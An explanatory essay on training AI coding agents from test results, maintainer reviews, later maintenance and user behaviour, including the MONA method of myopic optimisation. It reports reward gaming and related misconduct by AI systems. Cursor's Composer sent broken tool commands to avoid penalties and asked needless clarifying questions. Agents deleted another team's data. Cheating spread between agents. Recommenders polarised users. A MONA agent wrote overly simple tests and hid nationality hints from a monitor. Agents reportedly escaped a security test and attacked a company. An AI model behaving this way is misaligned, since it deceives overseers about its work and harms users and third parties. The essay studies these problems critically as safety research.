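AI training for programming already relies heavily on consequences rather than opinions. A *coding agent* is a model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. A computer can test its work within minutes, and the result doesn't depend on how friendly the agent's explanation is.

### What automatic tests reward

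The popular benchmark SWE-bench, for example, uses real problems from open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, each problem comes with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. The second set passes before and after a correct fix, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent sees the problem description and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds only if every test passes. A developer can use the same check as a training reward, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

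Tests check only what somebody thought to test, and they can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real projects may reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found lenient tests when it examined agents' attempts to make slow programs faster. In 17 of 28 accepted fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the original slow code, so they were no evidence that the fix worked.

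In most shared projects, programmers submit each change as a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, someone responsible for the project, reviews it and may *merge* it into the main version. Over the following months, other people may reverse the change, repair its bugs or find it hard to build on. The review and these later events provide evidence about the quality of the change that the original tests did not.

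### What maintainers think of code that passes

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgements. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 changes by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68 percent of them.

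To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted scored 50 percent. Even then, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have failed review. Some were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

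The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as human programmers usually can, so METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models could do. Newer models may also do better. METR found some sign that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance, but it largely disappeared when METR counted only the best model at each date.

Reviewers often ask for corrections before they accept an agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 45.1 percent of agents' merged pull requests needed revisions, most often to fix bugs. A reward based on the first test run would not reflect that extra work.

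A maintainer's decision is still closer to an expert's immediate rating than to a late signal, and it can be biased. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked programmers how readily they would accept changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI's version than a person's, and 21 were more willing. METR avoided this bias by hiding who wrote the code. Training an agent on ordinary merge decisions would not avoid it, and the agent might earn more reward by making its work look human.

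### What happens after the merge

A merged change doesn't always work. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged changes that were meant to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered a worthwhile gain, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down.

Studies of later maintenance disagree about how agents' code compares with people's. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed contributions to 182 projects. Agents' and people's code needed similar amounts of maintenance overall, but agents' code needed more corrections and introduced more security weaknesses. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Rahman and Shihab, in which programmers changed agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that a smaller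 share of agents' merged pull requests introduced bugs, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the periods it compared.

The disagreement arises partly because late signals are hard to interpret. Code may stay unchanged because it works well or because nobody uses it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that which side looks better can depend on what researchers choose to measure. Projects also differ in how carefully they check changes. In Xia and Miller's data, agents' code received about 6 percent more maintenance for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review. An agent could therefore get a bad record because of the projects that used it.

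Late signals may still help developers compare agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that, on several measures, agents differed more from one another than from people. But *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) studied 1,210 bug fixes by five agents and found that most differences between agents in the number of new quality problems disappeared after adjusting for the size of the changes. An agent given larger jobs will usually introduce more problems, even if its work is equally careful.

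### Training on what programmers do next

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its models partly on users' behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company does this for its coding agent, Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of test problems. The cycle takes about five hours.

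In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Keeping an edit is arguably better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the user has to work with the code afterwards. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so a bug that surfaces a month later doesn't affect the reward, and a user who doesn't notice a security hole will keep the edit.

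Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

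Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulations, because real users want their work done. This is plausible for code that plainly fails. But Cursor's staff discovered the agent's excessive questions by monitoring how often it made edits, so users' reactions alone had not corrected the problem.

An acceptance rate can rise while the number of accepted suggestions barely changes. Cursor trained an earlier model, which suggests code as people type, on users' responses. It reported that the new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions would have changed by a factor of 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Users got about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement but much smaller than a 28 percent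 increase in useful help.

### How often agents still cheat

Rewarding results instead of opinions doesn't stop agents from gaming the measure. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and some of the tasks may not involve coding. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

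Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but that can't explain a gap of 62 points. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so training agents on outcomes doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. The tracker can't show which differences in training account for the lower rates.

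Agents that share a record of their work can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 34 percent after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Sharing information can therefore spread cheating among agents, even though it helps customers avoid a dishonest garage.

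### Why later rewards are hard to use

Developers could wait for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether a repair still works three months later. The difficulty is that other events affect the result in the meantime. Suppose an agent can fix a bug quickly or carefully, and the careful method eventually saves one hour of later repairs on average. The saving appears gradually, with a time constant of eight weeks. Meanwhile, new features and other people's mistakes add random variation in repair time, with a standard deviation of two hours for each week, independent of the week before. After $t$ weeks, the visible saving $s$ and the accumulated noise $\sigma$, both in hours, are

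$$s(t) = 1 - e^{-t/8}, \qquad \sigma(t) = 2\sqrt{t}$$

If the agent uses each method for half its fixes, the total number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference follows from the formula in the section on tutors:

$$n = 31.4\left(\frac{\sigma(t)}{s(t)}\right)^2$$

| Weeks waited | Visible saving (hours) | Noise (hours) | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 9,100 |
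| 4 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 6.3 | 2,500 |
| 26 | 0.96 | 10.2 | 3,500 |
| 52 | 1.00 | 14.4 | 6,600 |

Little of the saving has appeared after one week, and although nearly all of it has appeared after a year, other events make it hard to detect by then. The best time to measure is after about ten weeks, and even then the developer needs about 2,500 fixes to learn that one method is better. Each fix may involve dozens of decisions about which files to read and what to change. Working out which of those decisions mattered multiplies the number of examples needed, as it did with a tutor's individual replies.

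Usable examples are scarcer than the total amount of AI-written code suggests. *Will It Survive?* (2026) started with 932,791 agent pull requests, but only 1,470 were left after the researchers limited the sample to merged changes they could trace in projects with comparable human work. An AI developer with its own records wouldn't need the human comparison and would lose fewer examples, but many users would still reject the changes, abandon the project or keep their later work private.

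The model may also be out of date before the result arrives. If Cursor released a version every five hours, it would have released 336 more by the end of the ten-week wait. Developers can train a new model on an old model's results, but Jackson and colleagues say this is harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents with longer tasks to receive less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

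### When a distant reward favors changing the user

Another objection to long horizons would remain even with better data. A model trained to collect rewards over many steps gains from any early step that makes later rewards easier to get, such as one that changes the people who provide them.

Take a news feed that earns a reward for each click. In this invented example, a reader clicks on balanced articles on 50 percent of days. The reader clicks on one-sided articles on only 40 percent of days at first, but after five days of them becomes more partisan and clicks on 80 percent of days. A system that counts only today's clicks chooses the balanced article. Over 30 days, the balanced feed earns an average of 15 clicks, while the one-sided feed earns

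$$5 \times 0.4 + 25 \times 0.8 = 22$$

The one-sided feed is ahead from the seventh day, so a system trained on the month's total would learn to make the reader more partisan, even if none of its developers intended it.

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found similar behavior in a simulated feed of political content. Their system learned to polarize simulated users early on so that its later recommendations would succeed more reliably, which they call *user tampering*. In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting, before a recommender is released, how it would change people's preferences, then penalizing shifts beyond those that would have happened without it. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behavior and still kept users engaged.

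These simulations show that the incentive can arise, but not how strongly it affects real feeds. It is also hard to say which changes in taste are harmful. Someone whose music app gradually introduces them to jazz may be glad, although they would never have chosen jazz at the start. A short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to polarise people either. If one-sided articles attract more clicks on the first day, a system that looks only one day ahead will still choose them.

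### Judging one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to shorten the horizon without making an agent shortsighted. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." The agent learns from the reward for one step at a time, while an overseer, either a person or another model, rates how useful that step will be later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step $i$ learns to choose the action that makes the expected total of current and future rewards as large as possible:

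$$\operatorname*{mean}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount for later rewards. MONA replaces this total with

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The rewards that the agent actually gets later don't appear. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prepare a trick that pays off several steps later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

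Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those ten tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

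In an invented example, thorough tests and very simple tests both get 0.9 for correctness, which adds 0.09 to the total reward. The agent's program then passes 60 percent of the thorough tests or all of the simple ones. With ordinary training, the totals are 0.69 and 1.09, so the agent learns to write simple tests. With MONA, the first step earns 0.09 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easier or more thorough, and presumably keeps whatever habit it had before training.

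The agents behaved much as predicted. Across ten training runs, the ordinary agents learned to write correct but overly simple tests, then programs that passed them without solving the full problem. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests, but their programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both groups received the same kinds of reward and differed only in whether the second reward could influence how the agent wrote its tests.

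The experiment was designed to produce this problem and had only two steps. The researchers also instructed the model to act as a bad programmer at first, because it was already too good at the tasks to have much room to learn. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a large software project.

### What a short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less of the measured reward than one given ordinary training. In the coding experiment this was no real loss, because the extra reward came from easy tests. It would be a loss if the agent had found a good plan that the overseer couldn't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant.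 An overseer judging it beforehand might well have given it a low rating.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do after each action. If the expert is the best possible, MONA loses nothing. Actual overseers make mistakes, however, and in a simple simulated world the researchers found that the agent needed a longer horizon to do well when the overseer's estimates were poor. Longer horizons also made cheating more likely.

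A short horizon can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A programming agent that sees the expected outputs can write them into its program instead of solving the problem. A chatbot can flatter the user in a single reply, so shortening the horizon wouldn't reduce flattery if the judge still rates it highly.

### Letting the judge learn from results

A developer might get the benefits of hindsight without the dangers of a long horizon by showing the judge what happened after an action, then training the agent on that single action. The hindsight ratings described earlier work in a similar way.

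Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that the cheating came back. Their agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the task so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. When another model judged the rewriting by whether it mentioned nationality, the MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality.

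The researchers then judged the rewriting differently, by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and using the result as the approval. The agent learned to hint at nationality by making the summary sound more positive or negative, and the copy picked up the hint. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but its reward now included the later result, so it gained by influencing whoever acted next. A chatbot whose score depends on what users do after its advice could learn to nudge them in the same way.

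This is a serious objection to hindsight as a general solution, but it matters less for some tasks than others. A false claim about a television is a one-step problem, and learning whether it was true helps the judge penalise it. An agent that works for days and can change its own tests has many more ways to influence a later result. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because people could usually detect cheating and correct it. That is less reassuring now that Faisal has reported that OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. People detected the attack only after it had reached another company. It isn't known whether a long training horizon contributed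 to the attack.

A judge can also learn from an action's results without basing that action's score on them. A maintainer who has seen a shortcut cause failures can mark it down the next time an agent tries it, before anyone knows how that attempt will turn out. Similarly, in malpractice law, an injury may prompt the claim, but a doctor who made a reasonable decision isn't liable just because it turned out badly.

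Farquhar and colleagues did not test a judge that learns in this way, and it would have weaknesses. If a feed makes users more partisan and they say they are satisfied, a judge that relies on those reports will learn to approve of partisan articles. A developer who automatically updated the judge from new results every few hours would come close to rewarding the results directly. The safeguard is strongest when a person has to understand why an action led to a good result before the judge starts to reward it, but this requirement also slows the process.
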